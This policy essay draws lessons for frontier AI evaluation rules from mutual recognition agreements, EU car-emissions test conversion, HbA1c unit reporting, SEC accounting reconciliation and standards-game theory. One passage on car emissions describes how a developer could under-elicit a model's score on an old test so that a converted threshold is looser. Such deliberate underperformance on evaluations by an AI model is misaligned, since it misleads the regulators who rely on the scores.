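Under a typical mutual recognition agreement, each government keeps its own rules but lets the other country's certifiers check products against them. A European laboratory can certify that a radio meets American requirements, and the American regulator accepts the certificate without testing the radio again. The governments must agree that the laboratory can measure the interference a radio causes, but they can set different limits on it.

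The EU and the United States signed an agreement of this kind in May 1998. It covered six sectors, and half of them worked:

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Stalled, and the EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Never got past the trial phase |
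| Medicine inspections | Stalled until a new agreement in 2017 |

Two competent laboratories measuring the same radio signal with instruments should get nearly the same number. Mutual acceptance of electrical safety testing failed partly because regulators disagreed about who could approve laboratories. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, had its own approval programme and would not leave the decision to European authorities.

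Medicine inspections depend much more on judgement. An inspector visits a factory, looks through its records and decides whether its failings are serious. National authorities carry out these inspections in the EU, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to assess each country's inspectorate. The agreement allowed three years for these assessments, but there was still no working system at the end of that period.

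In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on foreign inspections that met US standards. From 2014 FDA staff observed European authorities auditing one another. The US and the EU signed a new agreement in 2017, and the FDA recognised eight national authorities that autumn and the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. Either side could still inspect a factory itself. Both sides also had more to gain by then, because many medicines and ingredients came from China and India, and inspectors could go there instead of duplicating each other's visits in Europe and America.

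Frontier AI evaluations are more like medicine inspections than radio tests. Evaluators need confidential access, and they have to judge whether they tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. An agreement to accept another authority's evaluations might therefore need years of joint audits, even though the leading models change within months. Auditors could make this manageable by assessing how an institute designs and checks its tests instead of approving each test.

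Institutes also differ in competence and resources. The FDA dealt with this by auditing and approving authorities one at a time. AI regulators could do the same and approve each institute separately for each subject, for example by accepting British cyberattack tests but running their own on biological weapons. Institutes without access to unreleased models might fail such an audit even if their staff were excellent. Unless developers or richer governments gave them access first, recognition would mostly benefit the institutes that already have it.

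A government might accept all this for consumer products but refuse to let a foreign institute make the final judgment about a threat to national security. It could keep the right to run its own test, as in the medicines agreement. This would reduce the savings, but perhaps not by much if governments used the right only for the few most capable models.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying governments instead of individual companies or models. A new international organisation would check whether each country's AI regulation met an agreed minimum standard. Members would ban imports of products that contained AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal is modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation safety, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

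One advantage of the proposal is that international inspectors would examine a country's regulator, so they would not need a developer's model weights or trade secrets. But if the standard required compulsory national oversight, the United States, home to many of the leading developers, could fail it, because federal frontier testing is voluntary and the binding duties come from a few states. Other members would then have to ban American AI products, which most of them could hardly do without, so the organisation would be under great pressure to lower the standard.

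Certification also would not remove the differences between tests. Two certified governments would have more reason to trust each other's evaluators, but they would still need something like Christoph's summary to interpret the results.

### Legal equivalence and the state laws

The EU already grants a form of legal equivalence for personal data. The European Commission can decide that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send it there without additional safeguards. The EU's highest court struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. Companies that had relied on those decisions needed another legal basis for their transfers.

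California and New York have a narrower version for frontier AI. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and sets incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

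Both provisions cover only incident reporting:

| Duty | Can a designated federal rule replace it in California? | In New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes, but the state must get a copy of the federal report |
| Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No |
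| Publish transparency reports | No | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | No | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | No such duty |

Under New York's law, a federal rule can replace the duty to report incidents, in subdivision three, but not the duty to report risks from internal use, which is in the same section. The law's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer cannot claim a wider exemption by analogy.

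Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the provision "federal reciprocity", but it only allows New York to accept a federal report and doesn't require federal authorities to accept one written for New York. New York and California can't use these provisions to recognise each other's rules or the EU's code, because only federal documents qualify.

A federal rule might also satisfy one state but not the other. A 10-day federal deadline for reporting incidents would be stricter than California's 15-day deadline, but New York could hardly accept it as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline. A developer would then follow the federal deadline in California and the state deadline in New York. A federal deadline of 72 hours or less could work in both states if the rule covered the same incidents.

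Once a developer has chosen the federal route, it violates state law if it fails to follow the federal document. This applies to guidance too, so California or New York might be able to enforce a recommendation that no federal agency could. Developers can avoid this by continuing to report under the state rule.

Both states must revoke a designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. Neither law provides a transition period. If a new president withdrew the guidance a developer relied on, the developer might have to return to state reporting as soon as the state revoked the designation. A prudent developer would therefore keep its state forms and procedures ready, which reduces the savings from using the federal route.

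The states have little to designate so far, because Congress has not passed comprehensive AI legislation.

California has a separate procedure for updating its compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department must consider thresholds in international standards and align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. But it can only make recommendations, so legislators keep control of the threshold.

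They could lose some of that control if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, even in the version with floor preemption, which would preserve only state laws that are more protective. A federal rule with a 48-hour deadline and a narrower definition of an incident would be stricter than New York's on timing but weaker on coverage. New York's regulator could refuse to designate the federal rule as equivalent, while a federal court could find that the state law was not more protective and strike it down.

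## What happened when other fields used two standards at once?

Regulators and professions in other fields have run two standards side by side and converted results between them. When the European Union changed its test for car emissions, carmakers were able to manipulate the conversion. Laboratories also convert results between two standards for a diabetes blood test, and this has worked almost perfectly. For decades, foreign companies had to convert their accounts to sell shares in the United States. The conversion was informative but laborious, and the US regulator eventually dropped it for companies that used international standards.

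### Car emissions in Europe

From the 1990s, European authorities measured a new car's fuel use and CO2 emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test designed in the 1970s. Carmakers learned to do well on it. For example, the rules let them charge the battery fully before the test, so the engine burned less fuel running the alternator. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020), in *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, report that new cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. The gap grew fastest between 2009 and 2015, as the EU's first binding CO2 limits took effect. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions in a large sample of cars fell by 19.5%, but real emissions fell by only 5.8%, according to the research organisation ICCT (2024).

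The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), tests a heavier car over a longer and more demanding drive. New models had to pass it from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2018, with some exceptions for old stock, according to Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*. But the EU's target for 2020, an average of 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre across all new cars, was still based on the NEDC, so until the end of 2020 a car that had passed the new test also needed an NEDC figure.

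#### How the conversion worked

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed CO2MPAS, a program that simulates the old test from the results of the new one. The EU could instead have made carmakers run both tests on every model, but this would have doubled the work, and Dornoff and colleagues argue that it would also have let companies tune a car for one test and not the other.

A carmaker first declared a WLTP value and an NEDC value for the version of a model that needed the most energy to drive the test cycle, and usually for the version that needed the least. An independent technical service then supervised a WLTP test. CO2MPAS used the emissions measured in each of the test's four speed phases, along with details of the engine, gearbox and weight, to build a model of that car and simulate an NEDC run. If the simulated value was no more than 4% above the declared NEDC value,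 the declared value stood. Otherwise, the carmaker could accept the simulated value or ask for a physical NEDC test. Versions in between got values in proportion to the energy they needed.

The program also selected about 10% of vehicle families at random for a physical check. If a check found emissions more than 4% above the declared value, officials could raise the carmaker's average for its entire fleet. Hybrid cars were too complicated for the program, so their makers still had to run both tests.

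A single conversion factor would have been much simpler but much cruder. Among cars registered in 2018 with both values, the WLTP figure was on average 21% higher than the NEDC figure. Dornoff and colleagues found that the average ratio was 1.19 for petrol cars and 1.24 for diesels, and ranged from 1.15 to 1.24 across manufacturers. A common factor of 1.21 would have favoured some manufacturers over others without any change to their cars.

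#### How accurate it was

The developers of CO2MPAS aimed to predict the difference between the two tests to within about 2 to 2.5 grams per kilometre, according to *Introduction to the CO2MPAS tool* (Arcidiacono, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2018). For a car that emits 107 grams per kilometre, close to the 2020 average on the old scale, an error of 2.5 grams is 2.3%. They checked the program against 48 real cars and about 3,550 simulated ones.

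Outside checks gave mixed results. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment, compared official values for 24 versions of five car models. The CO2MPAS values were on average 11% higher than those from the old test. In a later project, Transport & Environment had an independent laboratory test three cars, and the CO2MPAS values were on average within about 1% of the measured NEDC values.

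The samples are small, but the two findings are compatible. The first compared CO2MPAS with NEDC values that carmakers had obtained under the old test's loose rules, and it used official WLTP results that may already have been too high. The second used tests by an independent laboratory, in which the WLTP result was only 2% above the NEDC result, compared with 19% in the official figures for the same cars. Most of the official difference between the two scales seems to have come from how carmakers prepared and ran the tests.

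The program had to reproduce some of the old test's faults. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) says the CO2 requirements must remain comparably strict after the change. Officials therefore decided that the simulated NEDC run should start with a full battery, although the new test forbids charging it beforehand. A more realistic simulation would have raised every car's NEDC value and made the 2020 target harder to meet. Anyone converting new results for use with an old legal limit has to decide which of the old test's errors to keep.

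#### How carmakers could manipulate it

The incentive came from the way the EU translated the targets. For 2021 to 2024, it multiplied each manufacturer's 2020 target by the ratio of its average declared WLTP emissions to its average NEDC emissions in 2020:

new target = old target × (WLTP average ÷ NEDC average)

The 2020 target used the old NEDC scale, so a high WLTP figure that year did not count against a carmaker, and it made the next four years' targets easier to meet. A low NEDC figure helped the carmaker meet the 2020 target and also made the later targets easier.

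Carmakers could lower the NEDC figure by using the 4% tolerance, which was meant to cover errors in the simulation. Since physical NEDC tests gave the same result to within about 1%, a company that had already tested its car knew how much of the tolerance it could safely use. It could raise the WLTP figure by declaring a higher value than it had measured. The rules set no upper limit on the declared value because nobody had expected a carmaker to overstate its emissions.

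Some carmakers appear to have gone further and inflated their WLTP results. In July 2018 the Commission reported that carmakers had run WLTP tests with the start-stop system switched off and with flat batteries, so that the engine burned extra fuel to recharge them. It estimated that these measures, together with higher engine speeds, had raised the WLTP results of two cars by about 5%. *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, an article from the British vehicle-leasing trade body BVRLA, reports that the Commission also compared declared and measured WLTP values in 114 sets of data. The declared values were 4.5% higher on average and 13% higher at most. Under the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% lower than measured ones.

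The carmakers denied manipulation. The industry association said it would be "counterproductive" to report higher emissions, while Volkswagen pointed out that independent institutes had run the tests, according to the news site Seed Daily. Transport & Environment argued that because some countries tax cars by their CO2 emissions, no company would have overstated them unless its competitors had agreed to do the same. That inference is weak, since advertisements still mostly used NEDC values and customers had no idea what a normal WLTP value was, as Dornoff and colleagues note. Each company therefore had a reason to overstate its emissions without any agreement.

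#### What the Commission fixed, and what it missed

In December 2018 the Commission required carmakers to use the same fuel-saving devices and gear-shifting strategy in both tests, and to report measured WLTP values as well as declared ones. The EU decided to use the measured values in the formula for the targets from 2025, but left the 2021–2024 targets tied to the declared values because that part was already law.

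Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, later compared declared and measured values across the whole market for cars registered in 2020. On average, the declared WLTP value was 4.8% higher than the measured one, slightly more than in 2018. Some of this gap had legitimate causes, since a carmaker that ran only one test had to add a margin of 1%, and many add more in case a car from the production line does slightly worse in a later check. But Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2%, while Seat and Ford's German company averaged more than 6%, so companies evidently had some choice over the size of the gap.

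A carmaker that stopped overstating its emissions in 2021 could cut its official average by 4.6% without improving any of its cars. Using measured values instead of declared ones made the later targets stricter. The 2025 target was 93.6 grams per kilometre, but would have been about 98 with declared values.

However, the correction covered only half of the ratio, because the 2025 formula still divides by declared NEDC emissions, which could be too low. The table shows how much this could matter for a manufacturer of average-weight cars whose true emissions are 100 grams on the old test and 116 on the new one. It assumes the company understates its NEDC value as far as the tolerance allows and overstates its WLTP value by 4.8%.

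| | Accurate values | Distorted, with declared WLTP | Distorted, with measured WLTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC emissions | 100 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| WLTP emissions | 116 | 121.6 | 116 |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Old target of 95 becomes | 110.2 | 120.1 | 114.6 |

The EU would remove 5.5 of the 9.9 grams of distortion in this example by using measured WLTP values. The remaining 4.4 grams come from the NEDC figure.

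Better records would have made the correction easier. Carmakers did not have to report measured values until 2019, and Suarez and colleagues could not match about 200,000 cars to any test result. They also excluded 74,841 cars whose measured emissions were higher than the declared ones, which the rules do not allow. They still had usable data for 97.6% of the cars they needed, enough for a sound calculation.

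The overlap ended in 2021, when the targets moved to the WLTP scale. But the consolidated law (European Union, 2025) defines the 2025 target as a 15% cut from the converted 2021 level, so any error in the 2020 data remains in the limits. Checks on current figures are also weak, and the European Court of Auditors (2024) found insufficient assurance that the CO2 values carmakers declare are correct.

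An AI regulator would create the same incentive if it set the limit on a new test by comparing current models' scores on the old and new tests. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. A developer's model scores 20% on this test and 30% on its replacement, so the regulator multiplies the limit by 1.5 and gets 30%. If the developer had made less effort to draw out the model's ability on the old test and reported 15%, the ratio would be 2 and the new limit would be 40%. The developer would be harder to catch than a carmaker, because repeated NEDC tests should agree to within about 1%, while an AI model's score can change greatly with the harness.

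### A blood test with two units

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with sugar attached. The more sugar there has been in someone's blood over the past two or three months, the higher the share of haemoglobin in this form. Doctors measure this share to diagnose diabetes and to see how well treatment is working.

For years, laboratories reported this share as a percentage, but their methods gave different results. The United States, Japan and Sweden each set up a national programme to align their laboratories. The US programme, NGSP, tied its results to a large American trial of diabetes treatment, so that doctors could compare a patient's result with the risks found in that trial. Its numbers were consistent, but the method behind them measured other substances along with HbA1c.

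The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) then developed a more specific reference method, which uses purified HbA1c to calibrate the measurement. It gave lower percentages for the same blood. According to Diabetes on the Net, a site for healthcare professionals, a result of 7% on the old scale was 5.3% on the new one. Someone who missed the change could have mistaken poorly controlled diabetes for a healthy result. In 2007 the IFCC therefore recommended a different unit, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), in which 5.3% became 53, a number unlikely to be confused with 7%.

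#### The master equation

Laboratories in both networks measured the same blood samples and fitted a straight line to the results. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the resulting master equation:

NGSP % = 0.09148 × IFCC mmol/mol + 2.152

A result of 53 mmol/mol converts to 0.09148 × 53 + 2.152 = 7.0%. The reverse conversion subtracts 2.152 from the percentage and divides by 0.09148. The same equation works in both directions, unlike the statistical prediction of one test score from another.

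The constant of 2.152 can cause mistakes when someone converts a change instead of a single result. If a patient's HbA1c falls from 8% to 7%, the drop is 1 ÷ 0.09148, or about 11 mmol/mol. Using the full equation would turn that one-point fall into a rise of about 13 mmol/mol, because it includes the constant, which cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. Relative changes also differ between the scales. Going from 7% to 8% is a 14% rise on the old scale, but in mmol/mol it is a 21% rise, from 53 to 64.

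Rounding can also matter near a threshold. American doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5%, which converts to 48 mmol/mol. A result of 47 mmol/mol is one unit below that limit, but it converts to 6.45%, which a laboratory would report as 6.5%, exactly at the limit. A laboratory can avoid this problem by calculating both numbers from the original measurement before rounding.

#### How well it has held

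The equation depends on the agreement between the two networks, which the laboratories keep checking. An early review of 95 approved sets of reference data found no drift between the IFCC method and NGSP. The Japanese programme's results, however, drifted by 0.03 percentage points a year, equivalent to 0.3 points over a decade, which a single comparison would have missed.

For an individual patient, the choice of measuring device can matter far more than the conversion. *Comparison of IFCC calibrated HbA1c* found that one laboratory analyser was off by only 0.04 percentage points on average. A cartridge for use in a doctor's surgery read 0.70 points too low on average, and its results varied a lot. If a patient's true level is 7.0%, such a cartridge would typically show about 6.3%, and converting that reading with the master equation would not correct the error.

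#### Two years of dual reporting

British laboratories began to give both units on 1 June 2009. The plan was to drop the percentage on 1 June 2011, according to Diabetes on the Net, but the health service later moved the date to October. Printing a second number cost little, whereas adding a second railway gauge means laying track. Most of the work was teaching doctors, nurses and patients what the new numbers meant.

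New Zealand followed almost the same timetable. *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit from the laboratory to the consumer* (Florkowski, 2013) describes how laboratories there started dual reporting in August 2009 and have used only mmol/mol since 3 October 2011. The country also adopted a diagnostic limit of 50 mmol/mol, which converts to 6.7%. A person with 49 mmol/mol, or 6.6%, could therefore meet the American definition of diabetes but not New Zealand's. The disagreement comes from the different diagnostic limits, not from an error in conversion.

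The United States kept percentages. American doctors and patients had worked for years with targets such as "below 7%", which came from the major trials, and US diabetes organisations feared that an unfamiliar scale would confuse them. The master equation also let American laboratories trace their results to the new reference method while still reporting the old numbers, which removed much of the reason to switch. US specialists instead promoted estimated average glucose, which patients could compare with the readings on their home glucose meters. An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an estimated average glucose of 154 milligrams per decilitre.

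As a result, the two units still coexist internationally, with little harm to either side. This would be a reasonable precedent for compute totals if two rules counted the same operations and differed only in the unit, but it is a poor one for AI evaluations. Laboratories can split one blood sample and send it to every network at the same time, and the HbA1c in it is the same whichever test is used. AI models respond less uniformly to a change of test. When METR replaced its task suite, some models' time horizons rose and others fell.

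### Foreign company accounts in the United States

A company's profit depends on accounting rules as well as on its business. A company that expects warranty claims, for example, has to decide how much of this year's income to set aside for them. National rules on such questions used to differ widely.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, let foreign companies file accounts under their own country's rules. So that American investors could compare these companies with domestic ones, it also required a reconciliation to US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The reconciliation started with the profit under the home rules, added or subtracted an amount for each difference, and ended with the profit under US rules. It did the same for shareholders' equity, which is a company's assets minus its debts.

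#### Daimler-Benz in 1993

In October 1993 Daimler-Benz became the first German company to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. For the same operations that year, it reported a profit of DM 615 million under German accounting rules and a loss of DM 1,839 million under US rules.

Much of the difference came from hidden reserves. German law let companies set aside more money than they expected to need and release the excess in a bad year to increase their reported profit. Suppose a company expects warranty claims of 100 million but sets aside 300 million in a good year. Its reported profit under German rules is 200 million lower than if it had set aside only the expected amount. If it releases the extra 200 million in a bad year, its reported profit rises by 200 million, although the business hasn't improved. US rules limited these reserves much more strictly, so profit under US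 rules would be higher in the good year and lower in the bad year.

When Daimler-Benz reconciled its 1993 German accounts to US rules, the adjustment for reserves and similar items reduced profit by about DM 4.3 billion, and deferred taxes added back about DM 2.6 billion. Smaller items such as pensions made up the rest of the difference. Yet the company's equity was higher under US rules, at about DM 26 billion compared with DM 18 billion under German rules, because US rules treated much of the hidden reserve as belonging to shareholders.

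No conversion factor could have produced these figures, because it would have had to turn a profit into a loss while raising equity by more than 40%. The same factor would also have been wrong in the next good year. The reconciliation worked because the company had records of the individual items. An itemised record of training compute allows the same kind of conversion.

#### What reconciliation cost and told investors

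A foreign company had to apply two sets of rules to the same transactions every year and pay auditors to check both. The total cost is hard to determine. *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the decision to end the requirement as a "major rule". Rules usually get this label because officials expect them to have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, but that effect can include more than savings on paperwork.

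Studies of the benefits disagree, partly because they cover different periods. Amir, Harris and Venuti (1993) found that the reconciliations helped to explain the share prices of foreign companies, which suggests that they contained information investors could use. Kim, Li and Li (2012) found no evidence that, after the SEC dropped the requirement for users of international standards, these companies' shares became harder to trade or investors demanded a higher return.

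Both results could be right. In the earlier period, companies were converting from many national systems, some of which allowed large hidden reserves. By 2007 most of the companies affected used International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which were much closer to US rules. As two systems converge, a reconciliation gives investors less new information but still requires much of the same work. Investors may also have found substitutes for it, such as analysts' adjustments. The later study therefore does not show that the requirement had always been useless.

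#### How the requirement ended

The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) lets foreign companies file accounts under IFRS without reconciling them to US rules. The SEC approved the change in November 2007, and it took effect on 4 March 2008, covering financial years ending after 15 November 2007. Companies that used other national rules still had to reconcile.

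The SEC accepted only the version of IFRS issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The European Union had adopted IFRS with a change to its financial instruments standard, IAS 39, which gave companies more freedom in accounting for hedges (contracts that protect a company against changes in prices or interest rates). Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements* points out that most European companies complied with both versions and could benefit from the SEC's new rules. They still had to arrange for their auditors' reports to meet the SEC's requirements.

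For a transition period of two financial years, companies that had used the European exception could reconcile their accounts to the IASB's version of IFRS instead of to US rules, according to Mondaq's *Countdown to the Elimination of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements*. This was a sensible compromise because those companies had to explain one known difference instead of dozens.

The SEC also refused local versions because it believed that accepting only the IASB's text would encourage the spread of a uniform global standard, according to Troutman's *GAAP Reconciliation Eliminated for IFRS Financial Statements*. AI regulators will face the same choice if they adopt an international evaluation standard with local changes. An authority that promises to accept results under "the international standard" should specify which text it means, or a developer could submit a result that follows a weaker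 local version.

#### The convergence that stalled

US GAAP and IFRS remain separate, although many people expected them to merge. The American and international standard-setters agreed in 2002 to make their rules compatible, and in 2008 the SEC proposed a path by which American companies might switch to IFRS. The SEC never adopted that plan. Its staff did not recommend a switch in a 2012 report, and domestic companies still have to use US GAAP.

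The joint work had some success. In 2014 the two bodies issued nearly identical standards on when a company may record revenue. Two years later they published separate standards on leases, which both put most leases on the balance sheet but spread the expense over time differently. US rules also allow "last in, first out", which treats the newest stock as sold first, but IFRS forbids it. When prices are rising, this method lowers a company's taxable profit, and US tax law generally requires a company that uses it for tax to use it in its published accounts too. Many American companies therefore had a financial reason to oppose a switch to IFRS.

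Dropping the reconciliation also removed some of the pressure to converge, because foreign companies no longer had to pay to reconcile the remaining differences, and American companies that reported only at home had never had to. Foreign companies' accounts were now legally accepted without reconciliation, but investors had to compare the two systems themselves.

The accounting case offers only limited encouragement for AI. When the SEC stopped requiring figures under US accounting standards from foreign companies that used IFRS, it could rely on audit firms with long experience of IFRS and on a professional system that could discipline them. It could also read the accounts and question the company. Companies that audit AI developers have no comparable record, and Illinois's annual audits do not begin until 2028.

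### What made translation succeed or fail

The three conversions used different methods, but their results depended on a few conditions that also apply to AI.

| Condition | Car emissions | HbA1c | Company accounts | AI compute and evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standards describe the same thing | Partly: the same car, but with a different drive and preparation | Nearly: the same samples, with a more specific method | Yes, the same transactions, but with different rules for valuing and timing them | Usually for compute; often not for evaluations |
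| Detailed records allow recalculation | Only in part, because measured values were missing at first | Yes, from the original measurement | Yes, item by item | Yes for compute if the developer itemises it; sometimes for evaluations |
| Someone keeps checking the conversion | Random physical tests of about 10% of vehicle families | Reference laboratories compare samples regularly | Auditors and the SEC | Rarely; METR has run some models on two task suites |
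| The reporting party gains from distorting the conversion | Yes, through easier future targets | No, laboratories gain nothing | Possibly, since managers like to show a steady profit | Yes, if a threshold or pass mark depends on the result |
| The measured quantity stays stable | Yes, if the car and test settings stay the same | Yes, though devices can drift | Past transactions do not change, but estimates do | Yes for a finished training run; no for scores that depend on the harness |
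| The overlap has an end date | Yes, the end of 2020 | Yes in the UK and New Zealand; no in the United States | No, until the SEC's decision in 2007 | Rarely; the EU's code of practice has none |

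## Why do rival standards last, and how do they end?

Rival standards can survive for decades even when everyone who uses them would be better off with a single standard, because somebody has to give up their own and each side would rather the other did. Economists worked this out in the 1980s by studying products such as telephones and computers. Political scientists add that the outcome often depends on who has the power to impose a choice. These theories explain some of what has happened to AI rules, but part of the economics does not apply to governments, which differ from people buying telephones.

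### Network effects and old standards

A product has a network effect when each user benefits more as the number of users grows. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this benefit. A telephone is more useful when more people own one. A popular computer attracts more software, so its buyers benefit each other indirectly. A common make of car is easier to repair because more mechanics know it.

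In their model, a consumer is willing to pay this amount for a product:

r + v(y)

Here r is what the product is worth to that consumer on its own, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that consumers expect to have y users. The extra value rises with y, but each additional user adds less than the one before. Firms whose products work together share one network, while incompatible products each have their own. Expectations can be self-fulfilling in this model, because consumers who expect one firm to dominate will pay more for its product, which makes it dominate.

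The shape of v also explains why firms disagree about compatibility. Suppose v(y) is the square root of y, with y in millions, and two incompatible networks have 8 million and 2 million users. Connecting them raises the extra value from 2.83 to 3.16 for each user of the large network and from 1.41 to 3.16 for each user of the small one, a gain about five times as large. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit, while small firms tend to favour it even in some cases where it costs more than it is worth.

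Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard. If all firms have the same preferences and know it, they will switch together. But if each firm is unsure whether the others would follow, they may all wait, a problem known as excess inertia. In 1986 Farrell and Saloner added an installed base, meaning the people who already use the old standard. Those who switch early have few others to connect with, so switching hurts them more than those who switch later. An industry can also switch too readily, because newcomers who choose the new standard ignore the loss to people still using the old one.

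For AI rules, the installed base consists mainly of compliance work. Once a developer has set up its logs to match the EU's way of counting compute, trained its staff and negotiated with auditors, it has a reason to oppose a better rule that would make it start again.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this literature exaggerates the problem because ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. For example, a company that owns two networks has an incentive to connect them if the benefit exceeds the cost. Governments cannot take ownership of each other's regulators, but they can sign treaties or write equivalence clauses into law.

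### Converters and other routes to compatibility

Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn (1988) studied "gateway technologies", which connect incompatible systems. One of these, the rotary converter, let electricity companies in the 1890s supply their existing direct-current networks from alternating-current power stations. The companies could move towards alternating current without scrapping all their old equipment at once, which helped alternating current become the standard.

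Converters can also prolong the split between rival standards. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) finds that converters can make matters worse, although markets without them are often inefficient too. People who can get part of the benefit of a common standard from a converter have less reason to adopt one. The split between US and international accounting rules, which outlasted the SEC's reconciliation requirement, is consistent with this. The paper also finds that a firm that is the only supplier of one technology may want to make conversion costly.

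*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* is more optimistic. In its model, unless network effects are very large, competing firms agree to provide converters cheaply, and society sometimes gains. The firms agree partly because converters reduce price competition between them. Regulators don't compete on price, so they lack this motive.

Converters are one of the four routes to compatibility compared in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011). The others are a standards war, in which rivals compete until one wins; negotiation in a standards body; and imposition by a powerful company, customer or government. The paper treats using several systems at once as closely related to using a converter. Dual reporting is the AI equivalent of using several systems.

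Negotiations lead to a common standard more often than standards wars do, but they tend to take longer. A war can also make customers wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite a finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs. Negotiation takes time because most accredited US standards bodies require a large majority and a formal reply to every good-faith objection. One solution is to agree on a partial standard, which makes it easier to convert the rest. The eight points that government institutes agreed on in San Diego resemble such a standard, because they cover how to describe an evaluation and leave the choice of test open.

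### A game between two jurisdictions

Suppose two governments, A and B, each have a standard for evaluating frontier models. If both use the same one, the government that wrote it gets a benefit of 10 and the follower gets 7, because the follower has to retrain its staff and accept choices that suit another country's law. If each keeps its own, each gets 5. If they somehow swapped standards, each would get 2. A's benefit comes first in each cell.

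| | B keeps its own | B adopts A's |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own** | 5, 5 | 10, 7 |
| **A adopts B's** | 7, 10 | 2, 2 |

Either common standard is stable. If both governments use A's standard, B's benefit would fall from 7 to 5 if it returned to its own, and A's would fall from 10 to 2 if it switched to B's. Separate standards are not stable, since either government could raise its benefit from 5 to 7 by adopting the other's standard. But each would prefer to wait for the other to switch.

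Farrell and Simcoe use a game with the same structure. By their reasoning, the governments will push harder for their own standards as authorship becomes more valuable. Here a government that adopts another's standard gains 2 from compatibility, and the government that wrote the standard gains 3 more, so authorship is worth more than compatibility.

If neither government can predict what the other will do, the game has a third equilibrium in which each keeps its own standard 80% of the time. Both then keep their own standards in 64% of cases and reach a common standard in only 32%. Each gets an average payoff of 6, less than it would get by agreeing to follow the other's standard.

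Holding out can be rational for a while. If the benefits are annual and the standards will last three years, a government that follows at once gets 21. One that holds out for t years before the other gives in gets:

5t + 10(3 − t)

This is more than 21 if t is less than 1.8 years. But if both governments reason this way, together they lose 7 for every year they wait.

Now suppose a converter raises the value of separate standards to 8 for each government. The follower prefers 8 to the 7 it would get under a common standard, so it keeps its own. The joint total is then 16 instead of 17, because the follower gains 1 but the government that would have written the common standard loses 2.

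The converter is harmful only if the governments would otherwise have agreed. If they would have kept separate standards, worth 5 to each, it adds 6 to the joint total. More generally, if a converter makes separate standards worth s to each government, it can lower the joint total only when s is between 7 and 8.5. Below 7 the follower still prefers the common standard, and above 8.5 separate standards are worth more in total. With s at 8, the author could also give the follower a benefit worth 1.5, perhaps by accepting the follower's reporting deadline. Both would then get 8.5 under a common standard.

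The example assumes that there are only two governments, that both know all the benefits, and that it makes sense to add those benefits together. It treats the two standards as equally good and includes the converter's cost in the figure of 8. Developers and the public count only as far as their governments care about them. The example also leaves out the safety value of a second test. If the extra dangers caught by using two different tests were worth more than 1 to the governments combined, separate standards with a converter would be better than a common one.

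### Power and the choice of standard

In the original game, once both governments share either standard, neither can do better without the other doing worse. Economists call such outcomes Pareto efficient, and the set of them the Pareto frontier. In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argues that governments mostly disagreed about which point on this frontier to choose, and that their relative power explains what happened. They created international rules where no state could solve a problem alone, as with the allocation of radio frequencies. They created none for radio broadcasting or observing the Earth from space, because power was uneven and they disagreed about basic principles.

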